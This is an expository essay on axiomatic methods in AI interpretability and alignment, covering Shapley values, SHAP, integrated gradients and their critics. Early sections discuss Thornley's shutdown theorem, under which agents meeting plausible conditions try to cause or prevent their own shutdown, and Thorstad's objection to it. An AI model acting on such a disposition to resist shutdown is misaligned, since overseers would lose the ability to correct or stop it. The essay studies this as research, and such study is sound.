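# What the axiomatic method has delivered in AI alignment and interpretability

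## What axioms can prove, and what they leave open

An axiomatic argument starts from axioms, which are conditions that a method or an agent should satisfy, and proves what follows from them. Economists and philosophers have worked this way for about a century on questions such as how to split a joint profit, how to count votes and what makes a decision rational. In the past decade or so, researchers have applied the method to AI alignment, which aims to build systems that do what people intend, and to interpretability, which aims to explain why a system produces the outputs it does.

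The axiomatic method is appealing because a few modest conditions can prove a great deal. Thornley (2025), a philosopher who works on keeping AI systems easy to shut down, compares such conditions to small hats that turn out to hold large rabbits. One such result is the theory that rational agents maximise expected utility. But a proof is about mathematical objects, and an AI system is software trained on data. Applying the proof to the system takes further work outside the proof, and many disputes about axioms in AI are about that work.

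### Networks, gradients and rewards

Most current AI systems are neural networks. For present purposes, a neural network is a function, meaning a fixed rule that turns one list of numbers into another. In an image classifier, the input is the brightness of every pixel, and the output might be the probability that the picture shows a boat. The rule contains a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Two networks with different weights can still compute the same function, that is, return the same output for every input.

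A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each input. For example, the function *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁ · *x*₂ outputs 6 at the input (3, 2). Raising *x*₁ by 0.01 raises the output by 0.02, while raising *x*₂ by 0.01 instead raises it by 0.03, so the gradient there is (2, 3). At (1, 1) the gradient is (1, 1), so a gradient describes the function only near the input where it is calculated. Training also uses gradients, but with respect to the weights. Software calculates how the network's error would change with each weight, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times.

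A language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. A program picks one according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Repeating these steps produces an answer. If another program carries out commands that appear in the text, the model can search the web or edit files, and people call it an agent.

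Developers usually train a language model first to predict existing text and then by reward. In the second stage, a scoring rule gives each answer or attempt at a task a number (the reward), and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) describes this as automated trial and error on a huge scale, and adds that the engineers have little idea what goes on inside the resulting system. Because nobody writes a goal into the model by hand, people have to find out after training what it is disposed to do, which is one reason why general theorems about agents are attractive.

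Both the model's choices and their results are partly random, so the goal of training is a high *expected* reward, which is the average of the possible rewards weighted by their probabilities. For example, an action with an even chance of a reward of 10 or 0 has an expected reward of 5, so it is better than an action with a certain reward of 4. Decision theorists call a set of outcomes, each with a probability, a lottery. They calculate expected utility in the same way, where utilities are numbers that represent how strongly an agent favours each outcome.

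### The parts of an axiomatic argument

An axiomatic result depends on the choice of objects as much as on the axioms, although people argue less about the objects. In elections, for example, the objects can be rules that take everybody's vote between two candidates and return a winner or a tie. The axioms require that the rule treat all voters alike, that it treat both candidates alike, and that a candidate who is tied or ahead win outright after gaining a vote. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that only majority vote satisfies these axioms. With three candidates, the objects can be rules that combine the voters' rankings into one ranking of all three. Kenneth Arrow proved that if such a rule respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two candidates solely by how the voters rank those two, it copies the ranking of one voter.

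Endriss and Schmidtlein (2025), in *What's in an axiom?*, note that a logician's axiom is supposed to be obviously true, whereas an axiom for a voting rule is supposed to be obviously desirable. Mathematics cannot settle which properties are reasonable to demand, so that takes philosophical or ethical argument, or common sense. They also repeat a warning from Thomson (2001), in *On the axiomatic method and its recent applications to game theory*, that researchers should start from the properties that matter rather than from the wish to characterise a particular mechanism neatly. The warning also applies to AI, where researchers can look for axioms that single out a method they already favour.

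The axiom of transitivity says that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It can be a prediction about how capable AI systems will behave, a standard for rational behaviour, or a specification that engineers should try to train in. Thornley calls work of the last kind constructive decision theory. An experiment in which a model's preferences run in a circle refutes the prediction but doesn't affect the standard, and it shows engineers that the model doesn't yet meet the specification. People who argue from such axioms do not always make clear which use they have in mind.

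Interpretability researchers turned to axioms because the tests they had were bad. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) used axioms to judge attribution methods, which score each input by how much it contributed to an output. One common test scrambles the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the network's confidence falls. But a scrambled picture may look like nothing in the training data, and the confidence could fall for that reason alone. The researchers could not think of a test that separated the attribution method's faults from the network's faults and the damage to the picture.

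*What are axiomatizations good for?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2019) argues that axioms help economists choose between theories when the theories are too new to test, when all of them have known counterexamples, or when the decisive experiment is impractical. Theories about AI agents far more capable than present ones fit that description fairly well. But the lack of evidence that makes people rely on axioms also keeps them from finding out whether the axioms have misled them.

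### Four kinds of theorem

A uniqueness theorem shows that exactly one method satisfies a set of axioms, as May's theorem does for majority vote. The best-known examples in interpretability concern Shapley values, a 1953 rule for dividing a team's winnings that is now used to divide credit among a network's inputs, and integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues devised for the same purpose. Such a theorem is useful in an argument because anyone who objects to the method has to name an axiom they reject. But the method is unique only within some class of candidates. Among methods that follow a single path from a baseline (a reference input such as an all-black image) to the actual input, integrated gradients is the only one that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Sundararajan and colleagues note that other methods satisfy the same axioms if averaging over several paths is allowed.

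Representation theorems connect behaviour with an objective. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the standard one in 1947. It says that an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms if and only if, for some utility function, the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes evaluating language models with related theorems for finite sets of choices, and emphasizes the "if and only if". A tester needs only the model's choices, not an answer key. If the choices pass, no further test of the same data can show that the model is irrational by that standard.

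Such a theorem allows the utility function to be terrible, as Andrews stresses. The function may also only describe the agent's behaviour, without the agent calculating any utilities. And the theorem gives no reason to expect that a given agent satisfies the axioms. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a data set in which 78% of people choose in a way that is consistent with utility maximisation. The same 78% satisfy the equivalent axioms, because the two descriptions cover the same behaviour. Restating a theory as axioms may make it sound more plausible, but it doesn't change how well the theory fits the data.

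When it is unclear whether anything can meet a criterion, it is useful to prove that something does. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a criterion for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The criterion treats the probabilities as prices and requires, roughly, that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy and a limited tolerance for losses can make unlimited profits at those prices. The paper then constructs an algorithm that meets it. This was worth proving because criteria in this area can be impossible to meet, and the paper cites an earlier proposal that no computer can even approximate. The paper calls its algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", since it wastes computing resources and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that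 is.

An impossibility theorem shows that nothing can satisfy all of a given set of conditions. Thornley proved that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of a button that switches them off. To be sure that an agent will leave the button alone, a designer must therefore be sure that it violates at least one of the conditions, which makes each condition a possible place to look for a solution. Thornley examined each one and found none that was clearly both feasible and helpful to violate, but described the examination as cursory.

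An impossibility theorem does not determine which of the conflicting properties to give up. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki, 2026) proves that four things cannot all hold at once: a complex environment, good performance by the AI system, an explanation of the system that people can interpret, and complete faithfulness of that explanation. Suzuki recommends giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts that matter for the application. This advice is probably sensible, but it rests on a judgement about what people need. A regulator with other priorities could accept the same proof and give up some performance instead.

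### From theorem to working system

Suppose someone has a correct theorem and axioms that everybody likes. Four more things have to go right before it bears on a working system:

1. The formal object has to match the thing people care about.
2. Somebody has to fix the parameters that the axioms leave free.
3. A computer has to calculate the quantity, or come close enough.
4. The result has to serve the task at hand.

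Matching the theorem to the network is the step that people most easily overlook. Shapley's theorem concerns games in which any subset of the players can take part. A neural network can't run on a subset of its inputs, because it needs a number for every one. To apply the theorem, researchers have to choose a value function, a rule for what the network *would* output if only some of its inputs were present. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, describes this choice as often the most consequential one.

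The same difficulty arises with agents. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that nobody in Thornley's model asks the agent to shut down. The agent only compares staying on with shutting down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something it has picked up on a walk than not eat it, but still drops it when told to. An agent could likewise prefer to keep running and yet prefer to comply when asked to shut down. A defender of the shutdown argument can answer that a dangerous agent may not care about requests, but that is an extra assumption that needs support from outside the theorem. The dispute is about whether the model describes the situation people fear, not whether the proof is valid.

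The choice of a free parameter can substantially change an attribution. Sarpong and Commey apply integrated gradients to the toy function *x*₁ · *x*₂ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1, using two different baselines. With the baseline (0, 0), each input receives a score of ½. With (1, 0), the first input receives 0 and the second receives 1, because only the second differs from the baseline. The axioms hold in both cases. The first calculation explains the change from having neither input and the second explains the change from already having *x*₁, so the user has to decide which change they want explained.

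Exact Shapley values require an evaluation for every subset of the inputs, or 2ᵈ evaluations for *d* inputs. That is about a million evaluations for 20 inputs, and exact calculation is generally infeasible beyond that. Even a small picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs. People therefore estimate the values by sampling, but halving the typical error takes four times as many samples. Integrated gradients needs far less computation, which Sundararajan and colleagues put at 20 to 300 runs of the network. With both methods, users get an estimate of the exact quantity that the proof covers.

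Theorems about agents have a similar problem. A premise such as transitivity either holds or doesn't, so if an agent's choices are transitive only 95% of the time, a theorem that assumes transitivity implies nothing about that agent. An agent that nearly satisfies the axioms may behave nearly as the theorem predicts, but showing this takes a separate argument.

Even an exact number that rests on agreed choices may not suit its purpose. Data scientists often want to know which inputs they can drop from a model without making it worse. The classical axioms behind Shapley values do not guarantee a good choice, as Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen showed with counterexamples that Sarpong and Commey report. A language model with perfectly consistent preferences would pass the checks that Andrews proposes even if those preferences were harmful. Suzuki's theorem rules out *completely* faithful explanations,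 but a less faithful one can be enough for an inspector who only needs to know whether a lending model relied on an applicant's postcode.

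## Shapley values: four axioms, one formula, and the choices that remain

Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule is the basis of SHAP, one of the most widely used tools for explaining model predictions. People disagree about how to represent a model as a cooperative game, which the theorem behind the rule requires, though nobody disputes the theorem itself.

### Dividing a joint payoff

A game, in Shapley's sense, is a set of players together with a value function *v*, which gives the amount that each subset of the players could earn without the others. The empty set earns nothing. Suppose that A earns 10 alone, B earns 20 alone and the two earn 50 together. A division rule has to turn any such game into a share for each player, and Shapley required four things of it:

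- Efficiency: the shares add up to what the whole group earns.
- Symmetry: two players who would add the same amount to every subset that contains neither of them get equal shares.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any subset gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the same people play two games, each person's share of the combined game is the sum of their shares in the two.

Exactly one rule satisfies all four. Let the players arrive one at a time in a random order, and pay each of them the amount by which their arrival raises the earnings. A player's Shapley value is the average of these payments over all possible orders. If A arrives first, A receives 10 and B receives 40. If B arrives first, B receives 20 and A receives 30. The averages are 20 for A and 30 for B. With *n* players, the formula for player *i* is

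φᵢ(v) = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every subset *S* that leaves out player *i*, and *s* is the number of players in *S*. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the players in *S* arrive before *i*.

The uniqueness proof breaks every game into simple ones called unanimity games. The unanimity game on a group of players *T* pays 1 to every subset that includes all of *T* and 0 to every other. Players outside *T* are null players, so they get nothing. Players inside *T* are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and by efficiency the shares add up to 1. Each player in a group of three therefore gets ⅓. If the game pays some other amount, the players in *T* split that amount equally, by the same reasoning.

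Every game can be written in exactly one way as a sum of scaled unanimity games. The amount that belongs to a group is what it earns beyond the amounts that belong to its subgroups. In the example, 10 belongs to A, 20 belongs to B, and the remaining 20 of the 50 belongs to the pair. By additivity, A must get 10 plus half of the pair's 20, and B must get 20 plus the other half. So at most one rule can satisfy the axioms, and it is easy to check that averaging over orders does.

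### Other axioms, other formulas

The theorem needs all four axioms. Always splitting the total equally among all players gives 25 each in this game and breaks only the null player axiom. Always letting A arrive first gives 10 and 40 and breaks only symmetry. Splitting the total equally among only the players who are not null also gives 25 each here, but breaks only additivity.

Without the efficiency axiom, one can use the Banzhaf value, which John Banzhaf devised in the 1960s to measure voting power. It averages a player's contributions over all subsets of the other players, giving each subset the same weight. In a game where three players earn 1 together and nothing otherwise, each player adds value to only one of the four subsets of the others, so each gets ¼ and the shares add up to ¾. This may not matter for ranking the players, but the Shapley value, which gives each player ⅓, is preferable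 when the shares must account for the whole amount.

*ESENSC* (Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative designed to reduce computation. It averages two numbers for each player: what the player earns alone, and what the full group would lose without that player. These averages rarely add up to the total, so the difference is split equally among the players with at least one nonzero number. The method needs 2*n* + 2 values of *v*, which is 42 for 20 players, while Shapley values need about a million.

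ESENSC also has a uniqueness theorem. With four or more players, it is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, the null player axiom and three further axioms. One requires the rule to agree with Shapley values whenever no interaction involves more than two players. Another constrains how the difference between two players' shares may vary from game to game. The third caps the number of subsets whose earnings can affect the result at 2*n* + 2. Hiraki and colleagues prove that the other four axioms already require that many, so the cap could not be lower. The cap serves to limit computation, and it is hard to see why anyone would want it otherwise. The theorem shows that a rule can satisfy the other four axioms within that limit.

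With this budget, ESENSC can miss what features contribute only in combination. Suppose that D always adds 1, while A, B and C jointly add 1 as soon as any two of them are present. The Shapley values are 1 for D and ⅓ for each of the others. ESENSC gives D the entire 2, because A, B and C each add nothing alone, and removing any one of them from the full group loses nothing. Such cases may be rare in practice. In tests on housing data with up to 16 features, where exact Shapley values were still computable, ESENSC stayed close to them, and closer than many of the usual approximations.

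### From a prediction to a game

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. The players are the model's features (inputs such as age or income), and the game concerns a single prediction, such as the one for a particular loan applicant. The value of a set of features is the model's expected output when only those features of the applicant are known. With no features known, this is the average prediction, which serves as the baseline. The scores therefore add up to the difference between this applicant's prediction and the average.

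Lundberg and Lee noticed that six existing methods all explain a prediction in the same form, as a constant plus one number per feature. They argued that among explanations of this form, only Shapley values satisfy three properties: the scores must add up to the output, absent features must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context. Two popular methods, LIME and DeepLIFT, could break at least one of these properties, which their users had not known. Researchers could now describe many methods as different ways of estimating Shapley values.

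In their proof, Lundberg and Lee wrongly claimed that symmetry follows from their other three properties. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample, the product of three features that are all 1 for the input in question and almost always 0 otherwise. Adding the features in one fixed order and crediting each with the resulting change in output satisfies all three properties, but it gives nearly all the credit to the last feature. The mistake did little damage, because adding symmetry back to the list of properties repairs the theorem.

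Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide credit in two small games. In one, three men win $5 because the best of them answered five questions correctly, and the other two answered four and none. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. The most common answers, from groups of 30 and 52 people, agreed with SHAP much better than with the rival methods. This is some evidence that people find the Shapley division natural when they can see what every subset would earn, but with a real model somebody must first decide what each subset would earn.

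### What it means for a feature to be absent

There are two common ways to supply values for the features that a set leaves out. The marginal, or interventional, approach draws the missing values from the data without regard to the known ones and averages the outputs. The conditional, or observational, approach draws them only from cases that match the known values.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much depends on this with the model *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁. The feature *x*₂ always equals *x*₁, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The input to explain is (1, 1).

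| | Independent filling | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected output, only *x*₁ known | 1 | 1 |
| Expected output, only *x*₂ known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected output, both known | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of *x*₁ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value of *x*₂ | 0 | 0.25 |

The model ignores *x*₂, yet conditioning gives *x*₂ half of the credit. The null player axiom applies to the game, not the model, and *x*₂ is not a null player in the game with conditioning, because learning that *x*₂ is 1 also reveals that *x*₁ is 1. Each column satisfies all four axioms for its own game.

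Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using conditional averages. Because these are hard to estimate, their general-purpose method filled in missing features as if all the features were independent. When features are correlated, the definition and the software give different numbers.

Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the variety of possible games makes the uniqueness result "meaningless" as a reason to prefer any one method. They also found conditioning fragile in practice. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditioning on the training data gave non-zero scores to the other seven too. After they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features got identical scores, because no two patients shared an exact value and any single feature now identified the patient and therefore the prediction.

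Their own proposal replaces each absent feature with its value in one chosen baseline input. They state the axioms for the model itself, so a feature the model never uses must score zero. Changing a feature's units must not change the scores, and if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its score. Under some technical conditions, only their method satisfies the whole list. This uniqueness theorem suits the purpose better than the original because it covers the step from model to game. It leaves the choice of baseline open, which can be useful. A rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change could use a baseline with their own age, so that age scores zero.

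Janzing and colleagues defend independent filling with an argument about causes. Age and income may influence each other in complicated ways in the world, but the causal structure inside the computer is simple, because the numbers fed to the program cause its output. We can find out what one of these numbers does by setting it by hand and leaving the others as they usually are, which amounts to independent filling. On this view, SHAP's software had been calculating the right quantity under the wrong description. They also report experiments in which independent filling came closer to the truth on linear models. But they took the truth to be each feature's coefficient times its distance from the average. Independent filling gives exactly that for a linear model, so the experiments illustrate their definition more than they support it.

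If one feature is the product of two others, filling it in independently produces impossible combinations that the model was not trained to handle. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out that a dishonest developer can exploit this. Other researchers had already built models that discriminate on real cases but not on the artificial ones, which made the scores look fair.

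Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22 because conditioning has its own problems. It requires a model of how all the features are related, and the results depend on which features one counts as players. In the earlier game with payoffs 10, 20 and 50, adding a feature C that duplicates B raises A's share from 20 to about 23.3 and gives B and C about 13.3 each, even though the predictions haven't changed. An auditor who lists a sensitive feature and its exact proxy separately will therefore report different numbers from an auditor who lists only one of them.

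SHAP's developers replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) that neither game is right in general. They tried both on two tasks. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, then set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when the rankings came from independent filling. In the second, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Conditioning found more of the 40 because it spread credit over correlated genes, including ones the fitted model had dropped.

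The loan result was almost guaranteed, since changing a feature that a model ignores cannot change its prediction. The gene result is more informative, but Chen and colleagues found that independent filling also worked better with a different kind of linear model that itself spreads weight over correlated genes. Their main point still holds, because someone who wants to contest a bank's decision is asking about the bank's model, while a biologist is asking about the disease. But their reply doesn't remove the practical problems that Kumar and colleagues describe with each game.

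*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) defines another game, based on the effect that setting a feature would have on the other features in the world, which requires some causal knowledge. In the example with the copied feature, if a hidden common cause produces both features, setting *x*₂ doesn't change *x*₁, and the scores are 0.5 for *x*₁ and 0 for *x*₂. If *x*₂ causes *x*₁, each scores 0.25.

Researchers still disagree about how to fill in the features left out of a coalition. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditioning as the standard choice, whereas Hiraki and colleagues adopt independent filling as the version in common use. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the right way to connect the model to the game "a source of controversy".

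### Is additivity a reasonable demand?

Some critics object to the axioms themselves, mainly additivity. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the others. *Feature Importance* (2023) questions why importance should be additive when features interact.

A model that multiplies two independent features, each averaging zero, illustrates the worry. If only one feature is known, the expected output is 0, so the two always share the output equally. At the input (10, 0.5), the output is 5 and each feature scores 2.5, even though the first is far from its average and the second is close to it. Kumar and colleagues consider such scores uninformative. But equal shares are arguably right for a product, since removing either factor removes the whole effect. On that view, the problem is that one number per feature can't describe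 an interaction, and a different division rule wouldn't fix it.

The formula can also be derived without additivity. As *Interpretable feature subset selection* (2020) explains, Peyton Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and marginality, which requires that a player who makes the same contributions in two games get the same share in both. A critic who rejects Shapley values because of additivity therefore has to explain why a feature's score should depend on something other than what that feature contributes. Kumar and colleagues themselves note that, without additivity, a rule could give every active feature of a linear model the same score, regardless of the coefficients.

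### Irrelevant features with positive scores

Critics from formal logic have tested exact Shapley values on small, easily checked functions. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses a function of three features, each 0 or 1. The output is *x*₂ if *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₃ if *x*₁ is 0. All eight inputs are equally likely, so independent filling and conditioning give the same values, and the controversy about correlated features doesn't arise.

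At the input (1, 0, 1), the values of *x*₁ and *x*₂ are enough to guarantee the output, 0. No minimal set of features that guarantees this output includes *x*₃, so Huang and Marques-Silva call *x*₃ irrelevant, yet its Shapley value is ⅛. They find the reverse problem at (1, 1, 1), where the output is 1. There, *x*₁ and *x*₂ form one of the two minimal sets that guarantee the output, yet *x*₁ has a Shapley value of 0. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the argument to functions with any number of variables, where irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones.

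Both results arise because the formula averages over states of partial knowledge. While *x*₁ is unknown, learning that *x*₃ is 1 makes an output of 1 more likely. At (1, 1, 1), learning *x*₁ raises the expected output from ¾ to 1 if only *x*₂ was already known and lowers it from ¾ to ½ if only *x*₃ was already known, and these effects cancel.

An obvious reply is that Shapley values and minimal guarantees measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that people promoted Shapley values by promising that a feature with no influence on the prediction would score zero, and that it is hard to see what other meaning could keep the scores from misleading users. This is a fair criticism of how people promoted Shapley values, but the null player axiom doesn't guarantee a zero score here, because *x*₃ affects the expected prediction before *x*₁ is known.

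The critics later moved closer to the other side. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, blame the value function alone and propose new ones to which Shapley's formula still applies. *The Explanation Game* (2025) bases its scores on one such value function, modelled on the games theorists use to measure voting power. For instance, a set of features can be worth 1 if its values guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. At (1, 0, 1) this is the unanimity game on *x*₁ and *x*₂, so they get ½ each and *x*₃ gets 0. At (1, 1, 1) the scores are ⅙, ⅔ and ⅙, so every relevant feature gets a positive score.

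### Choosing which features to keep

Data scientists who use Shapley values to decide which features to drop usually use a different game. The value of a set of features is the accuracy, or some other measure of fit, that a model reaches with only those features, as *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) describes. Two small cases show that keeping the features with the highest Shapley values in this game can be the wrong choice.

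Suppose features A and B are copies of each other. Either one raises accuracy 60 points above chance, and using both raises it no further. Feature C adds 25 points, alone or with any other features. The Shapley values are 30, 30 and 25. Keeping the two highest-valued features means keeping A and B, which gives 60 points, while A and C would give 85. Symmetry gives the copies equal values, and efficiency makes them split the 60 points that either could provide alone. The values therefore understate how useful one copy is and don't show that the second adds nothing once the first is included.

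Averaging over subsets causes a different failure. If a model scores 100 with feature A alone, 60 with B alone and 100 with both, B's Shapley value is 30, even though B adds nothing once A is in the model and nobody would consider leaving A out. For this kind of reason, *Feature Importance* questions why a measure of importance should refer to all submodels. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) warns that non-zero scores for irrelevant variables undermine both scientific discovery and feature selection.

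According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), methods that directly select a set of features satisfy versions of symmetry and the null player axiom, but apparently nothing like efficiency or additivity. That makes sense, because selection aims to find a good set of features, which doesn't require dividing the set's value exactly among its members. However, these weaker properties do not single out one selection method.

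### Computing the values

The axioms' most useful contribution to practice may be that they gave programmers a fixed quantity to compute. The simplest approach samples random orders of the features and averages each feature's contribution. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, instead samples sets of features and fits a linear function, with one coefficient per feature, to predict each set's value.

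LIME had already fitted linear functions this way, but its designers chose the weights by judgement. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. With *M* features, a set of size *k* gets the weight (*M* − 1) / [C(*M*, *k*) · *k* · (*M* − *k*)], where C(*M*, *k*) is the number of sets of that size. With four features, a single feature gets ¼ and a pair gets ⅛. The empty set and the full set get infinite weight, so the fit has to match them exactly, which gives efficiency. In their tests, KernelSHAP needed fewer model runs than earlier sampling methods to reach the same accuracy.

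Estimates of Shapley values can still be poor. Huang and Marques-Silva compared the SHAP software's output with exact Shapley values on 3,200 inputs from six small data sets. The two feature rankings matched completely for only 113 inputs, or 3.5%. This figure overstates the practical harm because they counted a swap between two nearly equal scores like any other mistake. But a user who treated the ranking as exact would usually have at least two features in the wrong order.

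Shortcuts for computing Shapley values in neural networks can also violate the axioms. Deep SHAP calculates Shapley values for small parts of a network and combines them layer by layer. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a product of three features, all 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline. The Shapley values are ⅓ each. If the network multiplies *x*₁ and *x*₂ first, Deep SHAP gives scores of ¼, ¼ and ½. If it multiplies *x*₂ and *x*₃ first, the scores are ½, ¼ and ¼, even though the function is the same.

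Exact Shapley values are practical to compute for decision trees. A tree reaches its prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, and many of the best models for tables of data add up the outputs of hundreds of trees. By additivity, a feature's score for the whole collection is the sum of its scores for the single trees. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues published in 2018, uses the structure of each tree to compute these scores. Where a question concerns a known feature, the algorithm follows the input's branch, and where the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. It keeps track of all subsets of features at once, so the computing time no longer doubles with every added feature.

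This version of TreeSHAP is exact for a particular game, however. Kumar and colleagues class it as a conditioning method but note that it can't credit a feature the trees never use. In the example with the copied feature, if a tree uses only *x*₁, TreeSHAP gives *x*₂ a score of 0, while true conditioning gives it 0.25. The software also offers a version with independent filling, which compares the input with background cases supplied by the user. *shapr* (2025) is a software package for conditioning, built because its developers consider independent filling misleading when features depend strongly on each other.

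## Integrated gradients: axioms for differentiable models

Neural networks lack the tree structure that makes TreeSHAP fast, but software can calculate their gradients quickly. People often explain a linear model's prediction by multiplying each feature's value by its coefficient. The analogous method for a network multiplies each feature's value by the gradient with respect to that feature, but the gradient at the input can be zero even if the feature mattered a great deal.

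Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*). ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, returns its argument when it is positive and 0 otherwise, so *f* equals *x* until *x* reaches 1 and then stays at 1. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and only *x* can have caused the rise. But the gradient at 2 is 0, so multiplying it by the feature's value gives *x* no credit.

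Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline *x*′ to the input *x*, then multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point in the second bracket moves from the baseline to the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is ½ × 2 = 1.

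### The axioms and the case against DeepLIFT

Sundararajan and colleagues keep the null player axiom, so a feature that the function ignores must score zero. They also ask for five other properties:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
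- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Efficiency, which they call completeness: the scores add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′).
- Symmetry preservation: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

The plain gradient satisfies implementation invariance but fails sensitivity. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two earlier methods that pass the output score back through the network layer by layer, satisfy sensitivity but fail implementation invariance. DeepLIFT measures how much each unit's input and output differ from their baseline values. It divides the change in output by the change in input, and multiplies these ratios where backpropagation would multiply gradients. The chain rule guarantees that gradients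 give the same result however a function is divided into steps, but it does not hold in general for ratios of finite changes.

Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate the failure with two small networks:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks compute the same function, because the expressions inside their outer ReLUs differ only when *x*₁ is below 1, and then both networks output 0. Between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (3, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT's basic rule gives 1.5 and −0.5 for *f* but 2 and −1 for *g*, because the value entering the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 in *f*, twice as much as the output, but from 0 to 1 in *g*, the same amount as the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation also scores the two networks differently.

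The argument for the axiom is that training can end at either set of weights by chance, and the explanation given to a rejected applicant shouldn't depend on chance. This is convincing if the question is about the function the network computes. But an engineer who wants to repair a particular network may need to know how it arrives at its output, and that explanation can reasonably depend on the implementation.

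### Why the scores add up

Efficiency follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let *h*(α) = *f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) be the output along the line. By the chain rule,

h′(α) = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives *h*(1) − *h*(0), which is *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), on the left and the sum of the scores on the right.

The original proof assumed only that *f* is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021) pointed out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that this isn't enough. For example, Cantor's staircase climbs continuously from 0 to 1 although its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas repaired the proof by requiring that *f* have limited steepness, as common networks do, and that its gradient exist at almost every point of the line.

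The second condition can fail in simple cases. The function max(*x*₁, *x*₂) has no gradient anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so integrated gradients is undefined there. Software still returns scores, but they depend on how it computes the maximum. If the slope of ReLU at 0 is set to 0, ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + *x*₂ gives scores of 0 and 1, while ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁) + *x*₁ gives 1 and 0. These scores violate both symmetry preservation and implementation invariance, although the theorem is sound.

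Small changes to inputs near that line can also change the scores sharply. At (1, 0.99) the first feature gets all the credit, and at (0.99, 1) the second does. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proves that ReLU or max units can make the scores oversensitive to the input, while a gradient that changes gradually keeps them stable. Shapley values with the same baseline are 0.505 and 0.495 at (1, 0.99), so they change only slightly when the two features swap values.

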